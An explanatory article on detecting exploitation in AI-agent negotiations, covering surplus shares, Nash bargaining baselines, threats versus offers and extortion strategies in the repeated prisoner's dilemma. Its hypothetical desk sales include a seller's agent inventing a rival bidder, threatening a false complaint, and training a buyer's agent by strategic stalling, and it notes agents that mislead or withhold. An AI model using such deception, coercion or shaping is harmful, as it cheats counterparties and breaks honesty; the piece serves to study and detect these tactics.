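# Measuring and detecting exploitation in interactions between AI agents

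## What a record of a deal shows, and four things "exploitation" can mean

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal in a loop. It plans a step, acts through its tools, reads the result and plans again. People and companies have begun to let such agents haggle for them. In The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a columnist describes how Meta's assistant Muse offered to phone the columnist's internet provider and ask for the retention team, in the hope of a lower bill. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) report in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate with its suppliers within fixed limits, though people still negotiate for the suppliers.

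So far, most cases with an agent on both sides come from experiments. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents built on Claude models traded the real belongings of 69 employees and closed 186 deals without asking anyone's approval. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a buyer agent and a seller agent bargain over the prices of real consumer products. Agents are used more cautiously in ordinary commerce. A developer wrote in Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) that agents able to complete a purchase were not yet practical, partly because people do not trust them to negotiate binding prices.

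When an AI agent gets a bad deal, its owner may suspect exploitation. If nobody watched the negotiation, most of the evidence is in the log, the stored record of offers, messages, moves and outcomes. Detecting exploitation between agents means working out from that log whether one agent took advantage of its counterpart (the agent on the other side) or simply bargained well. This is difficult partly because the word has more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them, but a chess player who exploits a hole in the opponent's defence does nothing unfair. Both senses appear in writing about AI agents, along with at least two others.

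### The vocabulary of a deal

In a hypothetical sale, a seller would accept $40 or more for a used desk, a buyer would pay up to $100, and their agents settle on $90.

The $40 and the $100 are the parties' reservation values, the worst price each would accept. These limits often depend on what a party could do elsewhere. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a study of bargaining between language-model agents, gives the example of a kilogram of rice that the buyer could buy on the open market for $2.00 and the seller could sell there for $1.00. Any price in between is better for both than walking away. The disagreement point is what each party gets if they walk away. In the desk sale, the seller would keep a desk worth $40 to them and the buyer would keep their money.

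The gap between the two limits, here $60, is the surplus. A deal creates it and the price divides it. The fraction that one party obtains is that party's surplus share:

seller's share = (price − seller's minimum) ÷ (buyer's maximum − seller's minimum) = (90 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40) = 83%.

The seller gains $50 and the buyer gains $10.

A seller can reach 83% by hard bargaining, which means seeking a large share by permitted means such as a high opening demand, patience or a real offer from someone else. One participant in Project Deal told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", and few people would call that exploitation. The limit of what is permitted is less clear, even to the companies that build the agents. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place, mais qui fixe les règles* that Anthropic is consulting law firms to learn how they defend a client without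 crushing the other side.

Two more terms concern agents that deal with each other repeatedly. A naive learner adapts to raise its own payoff and treats its counterpart as a fixed part of the environment. Shaping means choosing actions to influence how the counterpart learns or adapts. A naive learner is easy to shape because it adapts without accounting for the possibility that its counterpart is reacting to it.

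### What the log holds and what it leaves out

A full log of one agent contains its inputs, intermediate reasoning, tool calls and observations, a sequence that Reid and colleagues call a "trace". In the experiments of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, each agent writes its reasoning, then a message to the counterpart, then an action (offer, accept or reject) and, with an offer, a price. An analyst with both agents' logs can follow the bargaining line by line and compare the reasoning with the message it led to.

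Outside the laboratory, the analyst normally has only one side's records. Reid and colleagues point out that each organisation holds its own logs, and that a firm cannot inspect the design, configuration or running state of the agent it deals with. So the desk buyer's analyst can read the buyer's own instructions and every message between the agents, but not what the seller's agent wrote for itself or its conversations with other customers.

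The record therefore lacks the counterpart's instructions, which can matter a good deal. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed each participant about what to sell, at what price and in what style, and the answers went into a private prompt for that person's agent. Reservation values are usually missing too, because a party that reveals its limit invites an offer at exactly that limit. The consumer and the hotel in Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) each have a limit they may prefer to keep private.

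Simulations can avoid this problem. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which has agents run a simulated online business, stores every supplier's lowest honest price, so it can score how much of the bargaining range each deal left with the buyer. The analyst must still pick the right floor, since a fraudulent supplier bargains from an inflated one instead of the honest one. A market could also be designed to collect the limits. The arbiter in Cognizant's demonstration is ordinary code that takes the buyer's private ceiling and the seller's private floor, then sets a price halfway between the floor and either the ceiling or the list price, whichever is lower. For the desk, with a list price of $100 or more, that gives $70. This process also leaves a record of both limits, provided the two sides entered them honestly.

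Intentions are the hardest thing to recover. Philosophers disagree about whether a person can exploit someone by mistake, and with agents it is not obvious whose intention would count. Reid and colleagues note that a deceptive strategy can emerge while an agent is running, even though its owner never asked for it and does not know about it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues treat "lying" as a metaphor when they apply the word to a model. An analyst can more reliably establish what the agent did, what facts it had at the time, and how its conduct changed when those facts changed.

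### One price, four histories

Here are four ways in which the desk could have sold for $90.

- **The patient seller.** The buyer needed a desk by Friday and could find no other. The seller's agent asked $90 on Monday and did not move. The buyer's agent crept up from $50 and accepted on Thursday night.
- **The inept agent.** The buyer's agent opened at $85, added that its user was very keen, and agreed to $90 in the next message.
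- **The invented bidder.** The talks had stalled at $70 when the seller's agent wrote that somebody else had offered $88. Nobody had. The buyer's agent went to $90.
- **The trained buyer.** The two agents had already made 30 deals over similar desks. Each time the seller's agent stalled for many rounds if the offer was low, and closed at once if it was slightly above the previous price. The buyer's agent keeps notes on past deals and counts delay as a cost, so it began each negotiation a little higher than the last. In the thirty-first it opened at $88.

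Examples of all but the last are easy to find in the experiments. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which simulates bargaining in supply chains, varied how patient the parties were and found that patience shifted the split in the same direction at two different retail prices. In Project Deal, a broken folding bike sold for $65 when a stronger model acted for its owner and for $38 when a weaker one did, with the same buyer and seller both times. In one negotiation that Miceli-Barone and colleagues reproduce, a seller's agent presents $1.95 as a fair price for an item that it could have let go for $1.29.

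The price and the 83% are the same in all four histories. Even the full transcript of the last negotiation does not always distinguish them. The inept agent and the trained buyer leave nearly the same log, with a high opening offer, a quick agreement and no pressure from the seller. The transcript with the invented bidder would be word for word the same if the bidder were real. Anthropic describes a case with real bidders in Project Deal, where an agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and several interested parties bid it up to $65.

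### Four meanings

People who call one of these sales exploitative may mean that the split was lopsided, that the seller used objectionable means, that the seller used a weakness in the buyer's agent, or that the buyer lost out compared with some other outcome. These complaints come apart:

| History | Lopsided split | Objectionable means | Use of a weakness in the agent | Loss to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
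| Patient seller | Yes | No | No, the weakness is in the buyer's situation | Depends on the comparison |
| Inept agent | Yes | No | Only if the seller adapted to it | Yes, compared with a competent agent |
| Invented bidder | Yes | Yes | Only if the seller counted on its credulity | Yes, if the lie moved the price |
| Trained buyer | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes, compared with the agent before training |

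**A lopsided split** is the simplest of these to compute and needs only the price and both reservation values. The price alone is nearly useless, because the same $90 would have left the buyer with two thirds of the surplus if the seller's minimum had been $85. Even with both reservation values, the share doesn't distinguish the four histories. It can also identify the wrong party as the exploiter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. If she values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9% of the surplus, so by this measure she has exploited the water seller. Shares also change for reasons unrelated to anyone's conduct. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, doubling the retail price tripled the margin to be divided, and the buyer's share rose from 39.9% to 52.7%. It would be a mistake to fix a percentage above which a deal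 counts as exploitation; a high share is better used as a reason to look at the rest of the log.

**Objectionable means** concern how the seller got the price. Philosophers call this procedural unfairness, as distinct from unfairness in the terms themselves. Knowing more than the other party is not enough to make a deal unfair, since universities, for example, sell knowledge, whereas deception is the mark of fraud. To apply this meaning, an analyst needs the rules that bound the agents, such as a marketplace's terms, and the facts behind what they told each other. The buyer's log contains the sentence about the $88 offer, but only the seller's other conversations can show that no such offer existed. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also needed such facts when they had a language model grade their agents' honesty, so they gave the grader both true reservation values along with the transcript.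 The grades suggest that a search for outright lies would miss most of the problem, because agents who knew the other side's limit seldom told them and mostly misled or withheld information.

The trained buyer is the hardest case to judge. The seller's agent said nothing false in any of the 31 negotiations, and every seller is free to turn down an offer. If anything is wrong with its conduct, it is the pattern across negotiations, and few marketplaces will have a rule about that.

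**The use of a weakness** is what chess players mean by exploitation. Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, argues that exploitation is not unjust by definition. He defines exploiting a person as making use of them by taking advantage of a vulnerability, which includes the patient seller, who profits from the buyer's lack of alternatives. For agents, it is more useful to count only flaws in how the exploited agent bargains. Reid and colleagues call this "policy exploitation", in which an agent identifies a flaw in its counterpart and builds a strategy around it.

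A good result against a weak agent does not establish this. The seller who met the inept agent may ask everyone for $90 and have been lucky that day. The analyst would want to see how the same seller's agent deals with other buyers. If it asks competent agents for $75 and those that gush in their first message for $90, it is responding to the weakness. For the trained buyer, the evidence is spread across all 31 logs and the notes that the buyer's agent carried from one deal to the next. The seller's stalling over offers far above its $40 minimum is the most revealing evidence. A merely stubborn seller would also stall, so the analyst would again look at how the seller treats other buyers, especially those that keep no notes and so would not retain the lesson. Repeated games have a more precisely defined version of this pattern, called extortion, with a formula that an analyst can test against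 the moves.

**A loss to the buyer** is measured against a baseline, the outcome the buyer would have had otherwise, which no log records. An analyst can sometimes estimate the baseline by replay, which means running the negotiation again with one thing changed. One option is to remove the false message about the $88 offer. If the buyer's agent still pays $90, the lie was objectionable but cost the buyer nothing. Another is to put a copy of the buyer's agent from before the first deal into the thirty-first. The difference in price is what the training cost the agent's owner. The analyst can also replace the inept agent with a better one, as Project Deal in effect did for the owner of the folding bike.

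It is hard to say what a replay should change in the patient seller's case. The buyer is $10 better off than with no desk and $20 worse off than at the midpoint of $70, as in the other three histories. If a replay gave the buyer a second shop or moved the deadline to the following month, the price would probably fall. But the seller did not create the deadline, and a replay cannot settle whether the buyer was entitled to bargain without it.

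## Conceptual analysis: what the outcome should be compared with

Whether the desk buyer lost anything at $90 depends on what the analyst compares the sale with. The buyer values the desk at $100, so buying it at some other price b would have brought a gain of 100 − b, against the $10 actually gained:

buyer's loss = (100 − b) − (100 − 90) = 90 − b

The main candidates give these results:

| Baseline | Price | Buyer's gain at that price | The $90 sale by comparison |
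|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | None | $0 | $10 better |
| Equal split of the surplus | $70 | $30 | $20 worse |
| Going price of similar desks | $75 (assumed) | $25 | $15 worse |
| Price an average buyer's agent would get | $80 (assumed) | $20 | $10 worse |
| Truthful counterpart | Unknown, perhaps $70 | $30 at $70 | $20 worse at $70 |

In a real case, an analyst would take the going price from records of other sales and the average agent's price from test negotiations.

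Comparison with a truthful counterpart matters only in the history where the seller's agent invented another bidder after the talks stalled at $70. If the agent would otherwise have accepted $70, the lie cost the buyer $20. If it would have walked away, the buyer would have had no desk, so the lie left the buyer $10 better off. "Truthful" also needs a definition. Miceli-Barone and colleagues grade honesty on a scale where an agent that withholds information without lying gets a neutral 2 out of 4, and a 4 requires full helpfulness even against the agent's own interest. A seller's agent that earned a 4 would have disclosed the $40 minimum. Sellers don't normally owe buyers that, so the more sensible comparison is with an agent that said nothing about other bidders.

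Other baselines are more technical. Game theorists compare an agent's earnings with what it would have earned by playing differently, and call the shortfall regret. Researchers who train agents sometimes use the outcome when two naive learners play each other.

### Deals that leave both sides better off

The no-deal baseline is practical because the buyer's analyst can compute it from the buyer's own instructions, without knowing the seller's limit. But it's a very easy test to pass. As long as an agent respects its reservation value, every deal it makes is at least as good as no deal, including all four of the $90 sales. An analyst who used no other baseline would find a loss only where an agent had broken its owner's limit.

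The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in 1996 that exploitation can benefit both parties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the exploiter still gains at the victim's expense in such cases, by taking part of the surplus that the victim would have received in a fair transaction. The victim therefore ends up better off than with no transaction, but worse off than with a fair one.

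The main challenge to this view is the "nonworseness claim". Suppose that A has a right not to deal with B at all, and that a deal would benefit both, have the consent of both and harm nobody else. According to the claim, making the deal can't be morally worse than not making it. The standard example is a trader who sells generators at inflated prices after a natural disaster. We don't usually blame people who stay at home and sell nothing, so it seems odd to blame the trader.

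Most philosophers who write about exploitation doubt the claim. One response accepts the comparison but concludes that perhaps the people who stayed at home deserve more blame than we give them. Another is what Richard, in *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price*, calls the "reasonable view", that an employer with no duty to hire someone can still exploit them after hiring them. Similarly, I may be free to keep my desk without being free to sell it on any terms I like. Richard thinks this reply only partly answers the defence of low wages. Defenders of low wages also rely on an idea that Wertheimer popularised, that exploitation is a price out of equilibrium in a defective market, which they can use to excuse a low wage in a market that works.

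The nonworseness claim covers only some of the desk sales. It requires consent, and the buyer's agent that paid $90 to beat a nonexistent bidder consented because of a lie. The patient seller fits the claim best. Whether the claim applies to the trained buyer depends on if we judge the thirty-first deal alone or all 31 as one course of dealing.

For one question, whether a marketplace should cancel a sale and put nothing in its place, the right comparison is clearly having no deal. Cancelling the patient seller's deal would leave the buyer without a desk on Friday. Wood points out that preventing exploitation can leave a vulnerable person worse off. A price cap might do better than cancelling when the buyer has only one seller. At $75, the seller would still gain $35 and so have reason to sell.

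### The going price and the average agent

Wertheimer's own baseline was the price the goods would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side takes special advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. Kuyumcuoğlu, in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*, notes that this standard is specific to the transaction, so it does not depend on how rich or poor the parties otherwise are. The standard therefore suits an analyst who has a log of the interaction but knows little about the agents' owners.

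John Locke held a similar view in the seventeenth century, and his examples show how the standard distinguishes a high price caused by a general shortage from one caused by the buyer's own emergency. Locke thought that a merchant could fairly charge more for corn in Dunkirk, during a near famine, than in Ostend, where conditions were normal. But if anchors usually sold for 100 pounds, the merchant could not fairly charge 5,000 to the captain of a ship in distress. The patient seller's $90 would be like the price of corn in Dunkirk if desks had become scarce all over town that week, and like the price of the anchor if other people were still buying similar desks for $75.

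Not everyone agrees that an individual's emergency makes a high price unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who forgets their lunch and is willing to pay more for a sandwich. Charging that person more seems fine, but charging a drowning person $100,000 for a rescue does not. Both buyers are under pressure, so the degree and source of the pressure must also matter. The philosopher Ruth Sample objects that Wertheimer never explains why the market price should count as the fair price.

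AI agents raise a practical version of her objection. The analyst can only observe actual prices, which may come from a market where most buyers' agents bargain badly. If every buyer's agent opens too high, overpaying becomes normal and a comparison with the going price no longer detects it. For example, if better agents would have brought the going price down to $65, comparing with the observed $75 understates the buyer's loss by $10.

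The average-agent baseline has the same problem, since somebody has to choose which agents to include. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared three populations in a game where groups of three players traded coloured chips that each player valued differently. They recruited 216 people, then replayed the same starting positions with language models from 2024 and with programs that updated estimates of the other players' valuations and proposed the most profitable trade that, by those estimates, someone would accept.

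In the version with three kinds of chip, groups of people achieved 59% of the maximum possible gain, groups of language models up to 62%, and the purpose-built programs up to 80%. These figures measure how much value each group created, but not how any one deal divided it. The proposals are more useful for judging the division. People tended to suggest fairer-looking trades that others often refused, while GPT-4o made cautious proposals that left a substantial gain to the other models, which usually accepted.

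An average over agents that concede so readily would make a poor price look ordinary. Each population in the study also played only against itself, but an average for the desk buyer should come from agents that faced this seller's agent, or at least one like it.

### The equal split and Nash's argument for it

An equal split may look like a rule of thumb, but it follows from a well-known piece of mathematics. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two people should expect from a bargain if they are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He measured each person's satisfaction with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and set conditions that any solution should meet:

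- No other available outcome is better for both people.
- If their positions are symmetrical, they gain equally.
- Removing options that they would not have chosen leaves the agreement unchanged.
- Changing the units of either person's utility makes no difference.

Only one rule meets all of these conditions. It selects the outcome that maximises the product of the two gains over the disagreement point:

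(buyer's utility − buyer's disagreement utility) × (seller's utility − seller's disagreement utility)

If both parties value each extra dollar equally, the product for the desk is (100 − p)(p − 40), where p is the price. The product is 500 at $90 (10 × 50) and 800 at $80 (20 × 40), and it peaks at 900 at $70 (30 × 30). A more intuitive reason to expect a price near the midpoint is that, as Rasmusen observes in a paper on equal splits, the party with the larger share has more to lose if the talks break down and so has less reason to be tough.

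The solution changes when the alternatives change. Suppose another shop offers the buyer an identical desk for $95. If the talks fail, the buyer gains $5 instead of nothing, so the product becomes (100 − p − 5)(p − 40), or (95 − p)(p − 40). Its maximum is halfway between $40 and $95, at $67.50. By this standard, the buyer's loss from the $90 sale rises from $20 to $22.50. By the no-deal standard, the same outside offer reduces the buyer's gain from the sale from $10 to $5.

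It's debatable whether an offer that poor should matter. In models of turn-by-turn bargaining, an option to leave has an effect only if it is better than the deal one can expect from staying. A buyer who can expect to pay $70 gains nothing from threatening to leave and pay $95 elsewhere.

The Nash price also depends on the parties' preferences. If the buyer is short of money, the first few dollars saved may be worth much more to them than the next few. If the buyer's utility is the square root of the gain, the Nash product is √(100 − p) × (p − 40), which peaks at $80. The needier buyer therefore has a higher Nash price, which most people would not call fair. Logs seldom contain enough data to estimate such a curve, so analysts usually assume that each dollar gained is worth the same.

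Nash did use the phrase "fair bargain", and the philosopher Brian Barry later defended the solution as what an acceptable arbitrator would decide. He argued that neither side would accept an arbitrator whom it expected to give it less than direct bargaining would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the formula takes the starting positions as given. Suppose a burglar empties a traveller's hotel room, and she has to sell her phone at once. With more time she could get $1,000, but today she would accept $100 from the only buyer she can find, who would pay up to $200. The Nash price is $150, which is based on a minimum that the burglary has already lowered to $100.

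Two adjustments to the formula can remove the loss, so an analyst should be suspicious of both. One, which economists sometimes use, gives the parties different bargaining strengths by raising the seller's gain to a power a and the buyer's to 1 − a. With a = 5/6, the solution for the desk is exactly $90. Every price between the two limits is the solution for some value of a, so an analyst who estimates a from the observed price has nothing left to compare that price with.

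The other adjustment accounts for what the agents believed. Miceli-Barone and colleagues calculate one Nash price from the true reservation values and another from each agent's belief about its counterpart's value. If a buyer's agent believed the seller's minimum was $80, its belief-based midpoint would be $90. That price is useful for judging whether the agent bargained sensibly given what it knew, but it's a bad measure of loss because the seller may have planted the belief.

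### Threats that move the disagreement point

Nash's 1950 model covers only situations in which neither person can affect the other without consent. It applies to a seller who can only refuse to sell, but not to a seller's agent that can also file complaints or publish reviews. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats can affect the outcome.

In the first stage of the extended model, each party commits itself to a threat, which is what it will do if the talks fail, and the two threats together fix the disagreement point. In the second stage, the parties divide the gains from that point as before. If they reach an agreement, neither carries out its threat. Each party chooses its threat solely for the effect on the final division, so it can gain by threatening something that would hurt both parties, provided it would hurt the other more.

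Suppose the desk seller's agent threatens to file a false complaint that would get the buyer suspended from the marketplace. The suspension would cost the buyer $44, and filing the complaint would cost the seller $4 in time and risk. The buyer has no threat to make in return. The disagreement point is now −$44 for the buyer and −$4 for the seller, and the product to maximise is

(100 − p + 44)(p − 40 + 4) = (144 − p)(p − 36)

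which peaks at $90. When money is the measure, the price rises by half the difference between the two damages, here (44 − 4) ÷ 2 = $20.

This may correctly predict what a ruthless and rational seller could obtain, but it would be a poor baseline. The buyer paid $90 and the Nash price is $90, so the analyst would report no loss in a case of blackmail. The more damaging the threat, the more reasonable the resulting price would seem. To avoid this, the analyst can calculate the disagreement point from what each party was permitted to do if the talks failed. That would include refusing to sell or selling to somebody else, but not making the false complaint.

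The model also assumes that the parties are bound by their threats. In a single sale, a seller whose bluff has failed has little reason to spend $4 on a complaint. This is less of a problem when the parties keep dealing with each other. Abreu and Pearce, in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, extend the theory to repeated games with contracts and find enforcement much less problematic there. The trained buyer's history is a plausible example. Stalling takes up the seller's time in one deal but makes stalling more credible in the next. If the analyst includes the losses from those delays in the disagreement point, part of the rise in price will again look like the normal result of bargaining.

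### Telling a threat from an offer

To exclude improper threats, the analyst needs a test other than grammar, because "pay $90 or I'll keep the desk" and "pay $90 or I'll report you" have the same form. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in 1969 that a threat makes the consequences of refusing worse than they would have been in the normal and expected course of events. "Expected" can refer to what usually happens or to what morality requires, and these sometimes differ.

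In Nozick's best-known case, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beating and no slavery. Nozick judged it a threat. In another case, which *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses, a drug supplier who normally charges an addict $20 a dose demands that the addict also perform a disagreeable task. Morality, we may suppose, requires the supplier to provide no drugs at all, so Nozick used the usual course of events as the baseline and again found a threat. In both cases he chose the baseline that the recipient would prefer.

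Harry Frankfurt, another philosopher, thought the usual course of events was too unstable to serve as the baseline. The teaching handout *Coercion* (2026) gives his example of a merchant who raises prices. The customers are worse off than before, but the merchant has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which leaves the proposer's contribution out of the comparison. Without the desk seller, the buyer would have no desk and no complaint on file. If the seller refuses to sell, the buyer is in that same position, but filing the complaint would leave the buyer worse off.

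Hillel Steiner put the distinction into a form that an analyst can apply to a message in a log. His test, as *Coercive Offers* sets it out, compares the value to the recipient of complying (a), of refusing (b) and of what would have happened without the proposal (n):

- An offer has a > b = n.
- A threat has n > a > b.
- A "throffer", a mixture of the two, has a > n > b.

A plain proposal to sell at $90 gives the buyer 10 for complying and 0 for refusing, with n also 0, so it is an offer. Adding the false complaint changes b to −44 and makes the proposal a throffer. The buyer still does better by paying $90 than if the seller had never written, so comparing the outcome with the no-deal baseline doesn't reveal the blackmail. A demand for $30 to prevent the complaint, without selling the desk, has a = −30 and is a threat. *Coercive Offers* points out that the test is flawed because people can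 make offers that the recipient would rather refuse. A proposal to sell the desk for $110 is still an offer, although a is −10.

All of this depends on n, which the log doesn't contain. If analysts use moral requirements to set n, those with different moral views could classify the same message differently. The article *Coercive Wage Offers* criticises Nozick's reliance on prior rights and locates the wrong of coercion in its effect on freedom. It adds that even some people who favour a moral baseline would want it to include welfare as well as rights. A marketplace's published rules can settle many of these cases, but only as far as the rules themselves are acceptable.

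### How the baselines handle the four desk sales

**Skill gaps.** The average-agent baseline is the most informative for the inept agent. The actual price is $20 from the midpoint. An average agent would have conceded $10 of that, and the other $10 comes from this agent being worse than average. Comparisons with the equal split or the going price include the effect of poor bargaining but don't isolate it.

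**Weak alternatives.** In the patient seller's case, the Nash price already reflects the buyer's deadline. If the buyer had another week and could find an equivalent desk elsewhere for $80, they would pay at most $80 here, and the midpoint would fall from $70 to $60. An average agent given the same deadline would also pay more than one without it, so only the going price leaves out the buyer's personal circumstances.

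Philosophers disagree about whether exploitation depends on how someone became vulnerable. For Steiner, a low wage or a high price is exploitative only if an earlier injustice made it possible, such as someone wrongly depriving the buyer of other desks. Robert Goodin thinks the source of the vulnerability is irrelevant. One argument for Steiner's view is that buyers have less reason to plan if sellers must limit what they charge those who plan badly. An intermediate position would let the seller profit from the buyer's poor planning up to a limit.

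**Deception.** The equal split, the going price and the average agent's price are the same whether the rival bidder was real or invented. Only the comparison with a truthful counterpart changes, and the analyst has to estimate what the outcome would have been with one, for instance by replaying the negotiation without the lie. That comparison, however, fails to detect anything wrong in the other three histories.

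**Repeated dealing.** Looking at only one sale can greatly understate the trained buyer's loss. If the price climbed evenly from $70 in the first deal to $90 in the thirty-first, the buyer paid $20 more than the midpoint in the last sale, but $310 more over all 31. Recent prices are a particularly bad baseline because by the thirtieth deal, nearly $90 was the normal and expected price between these two agents, just as the beating was normal for Nozick's slave. The comparison should use prices from before the seller's agent began to stall, or prices paid by buyers it never dealt with.

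### What to decide before reading the log

Depending on the baseline, an analyst can report anything from a $10 gain to a $20 loss for the same $90 price, or a $22.50 loss if the buyer had an offer at $95. The buyer's owner and the seller's owner would obviously favour different baselines, so the analyst should choose one that fits the question before seeing the prices. The average agent's price is the right baseline for deciding whether to replace the buyer's agent, while deciding how much a lying seller should repay requires the price the buyer would have paid if the seller had told the truth.

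The reservation values should come from the owners' instructions as they stood before the talks began. An agent's later concessions are a poor substitute because the conduct under investigation may have caused them. The analyst must also list what each party was allowed to do if the talks failed, and decide whether honesty requires disclosure or only the absence of lies. Using the going price requires specifying which desks are similar enough and which weeks count. Using the average agent requires choosing which models to test and whether to give them the original buyer's deadline and information. If the parties have met before, the analyst must say which deals belong to the case.

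Finally, the analyst should decide how much uncertainty to tolerate. The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson points out that we can have good reason to think a transaction unfair without knowing which party gained unfairly. If records of other sales show only that the going price is between $70 and $95, the desk buyer may have overpaid by up to $20 or underpaid by up to $5, and the analyst can't tell from the comparison which agent got the worse deal.

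## Tests on records of moves: recognising extortion in repeated games

The complaint against the seller who trained the buyer's agent is about a pattern over 31 negotiations in which no single refusal was improper. Such patterns are easier to test for in a game with only two moves, because the log is just two rows of letters. Researchers have studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma more than any other game for this purpose.

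In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting earns more in any single round, whatever the other player does, but two players who always defect earn 1 point a round when they could have earned 3 by cooperating. Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile, because each player can reward or punish the other's last move in the next round. The 1 point for mutual defection works like a disagreement point, so a player's gain is their average score minus 1.

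### How one player can fix the ratio of gains

A memory-one strategy depends only on the previous round. It consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round (CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move first). Tit-for-tat, which copies the counterpart's last move, is (1, 0, 1, 0).

It was long assumed that no simple strategy could force an unfair division on the other player. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that many can. A player X can choose the four probabilities so that the long-run average scores satisfy

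S_X − P = χ(S_Y − P)

whatever the counterpart Y does. Here S_X and S_Y are the two players' average scores and P is the payoff for mutual defection, 1 point. When χ, the extortion factor, is greater than one, X is extorting Y. With χ = 2, X gains two points for every point that Y gains, or two thirds of their joint gain.

Press and Dyson proved this with determinants, so they called the wider family "zero-determinant" strategies. The equation above also follows from a shorter argument. Over a long match, X's cooperation rate is the same whether we count each round or the round after it, because the two counts cover the same moves shifted by one. The changes in X's cooperation from one round to the next therefore average zero. Suppose X sets its probabilities of cooperating so that the expected change after each outcome is a fixed multiple of (X's payoff − 1) − χ(Y's payoff − 1). Then that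 expression must also average zero. Y can influence how often each outcome occurs but can't change this average.

For χ = 2 and a multiple of 1/18, the calculation gives a strategy known as Extort-2:

| Last round (X, Y) | Payoffs (X, Y) | (X's payoff − 1) − 2(Y's payoff − 1) | Change in X's cooperation | X's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 3, 3 | −2 | −1/9 | 8/9 |
| CD | 0, 5 | −9 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
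| DC | 5, 0 | 6 | +1/3 | 1/3 |
| DD | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nothing in the last column looks especially aggressive. Extort-2 usually returns cooperation for cooperation and sometimes cooperates after a defection. But whenever Y increases its own score, X's score rises by twice as much. Y's best reply is to cooperate in every round, which earns Y 2.25 points and X 3.5, compared with 3 each if both always cooperated. With χ = 3, Y's best reply earns Y about 1.91 and X about 3.73. As χ grows further, Y's best score falls towards 1, at which point Y has no reason to cooperate, so an extortioner has to leave its victim some gain from cooperating.

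The strategy works best against a naive learner. Press and Dyson simulated a Y that changed its probabilities in small steps, always in a direction that raised its own score, while X held χ at 5. In all ten runs they plotted, X ended up with the maximum of 3.94 points and Y with 1.59, but they did not prove that this always happens. *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2022) later proved that such a learner ends in full cooperation even if later rounds count for less than earlier ones, provided the discount is not too steep. The proof covers the payoffs used here.

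If Y suspects that X can change its strategy, Y can instead refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' payoffs, in the hope that X will reduce χ. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. If X will never change its strategy, refusing lowers Y's payoff without changing χ.

### Estimating χ from the moves

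An analyst with a log sees moves and not probabilities. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, devised a way to work backwards from the moves to the nearest extortionate strategy. They give a record of 20 turns, set out here in groups of five, in which Extort-2 plays Alternator, a program that cooperates and defects in turn:

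```
Extort-2    CCDDD  CDDDD  DCCCD  DDCDD
Alternator  CDCDC  DCDCD  CDCDC  DCDCD
```

The analyst first counts how often Extort-2 cooperated after each outcome. It cooperated 2 times out of 2 after CC, 1 out of 5 after CD, 3 out of 8 after DC and 0 out of 4 after DD. The measured rates are (1, 0.2, 0.375, 0), while the true values are (0.89, 0.5, 0.33, 0). The measured rates do not fit the exact definition of extortion, so an analyst who required an exact fit would wrongly conclude that Extort-2 is not an extortioner.

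The next step is to convert the rates into changes in cooperation, by subtracting 1 from those that follow X's own cooperation. This gives (0, −0.8, 0.375, 0). An extortionate strategy's changes would all equal α(X's payoff − 1) + β(Y's payoff − 1) for some pair of numbers α and β, so the analyst looks for the pair that comes closest:

- After CC: 2α + 2β ≈ 0
- After CD: −α + 4β ≈ −0.8
- After DC: 4α − β ≈ 0.375
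- After DD: 0 ≈ 0

No pair satisfies all of these exactly. Least squares, the standard method for such cases, picks the pair with the smallest sum of squared misses. In matrix form, where C holds the coefficients on the left and p̃ the four measured changes, the solution is (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀp̃. Here it gives α = 0.08 and β = −0.155, and the extortion factor is

χ = −β ÷ α = 0.155 ÷ 0.08 ≈ 1.94

which is close to the true value of 2. The fitted changes are −0.15, −0.70, 0.475 and 0. They miss the measured ones by 0.15, 0.10, 0.10 and 0, so the sum of squared errors (SSE) is 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.01, or about 0.04. An SSE of zero would mean that the measured rates matched an enforceable ratio perfectly.

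The scores offer a rough check. Over 20 turns, Extort-2 earned 51 points and Alternator 36, or 2.55 and 1.80 a turn. The gains above mutual defection are 1.55 and 0.80. Their ratio is also 1.94, though such close agreement over so few turns is luck.

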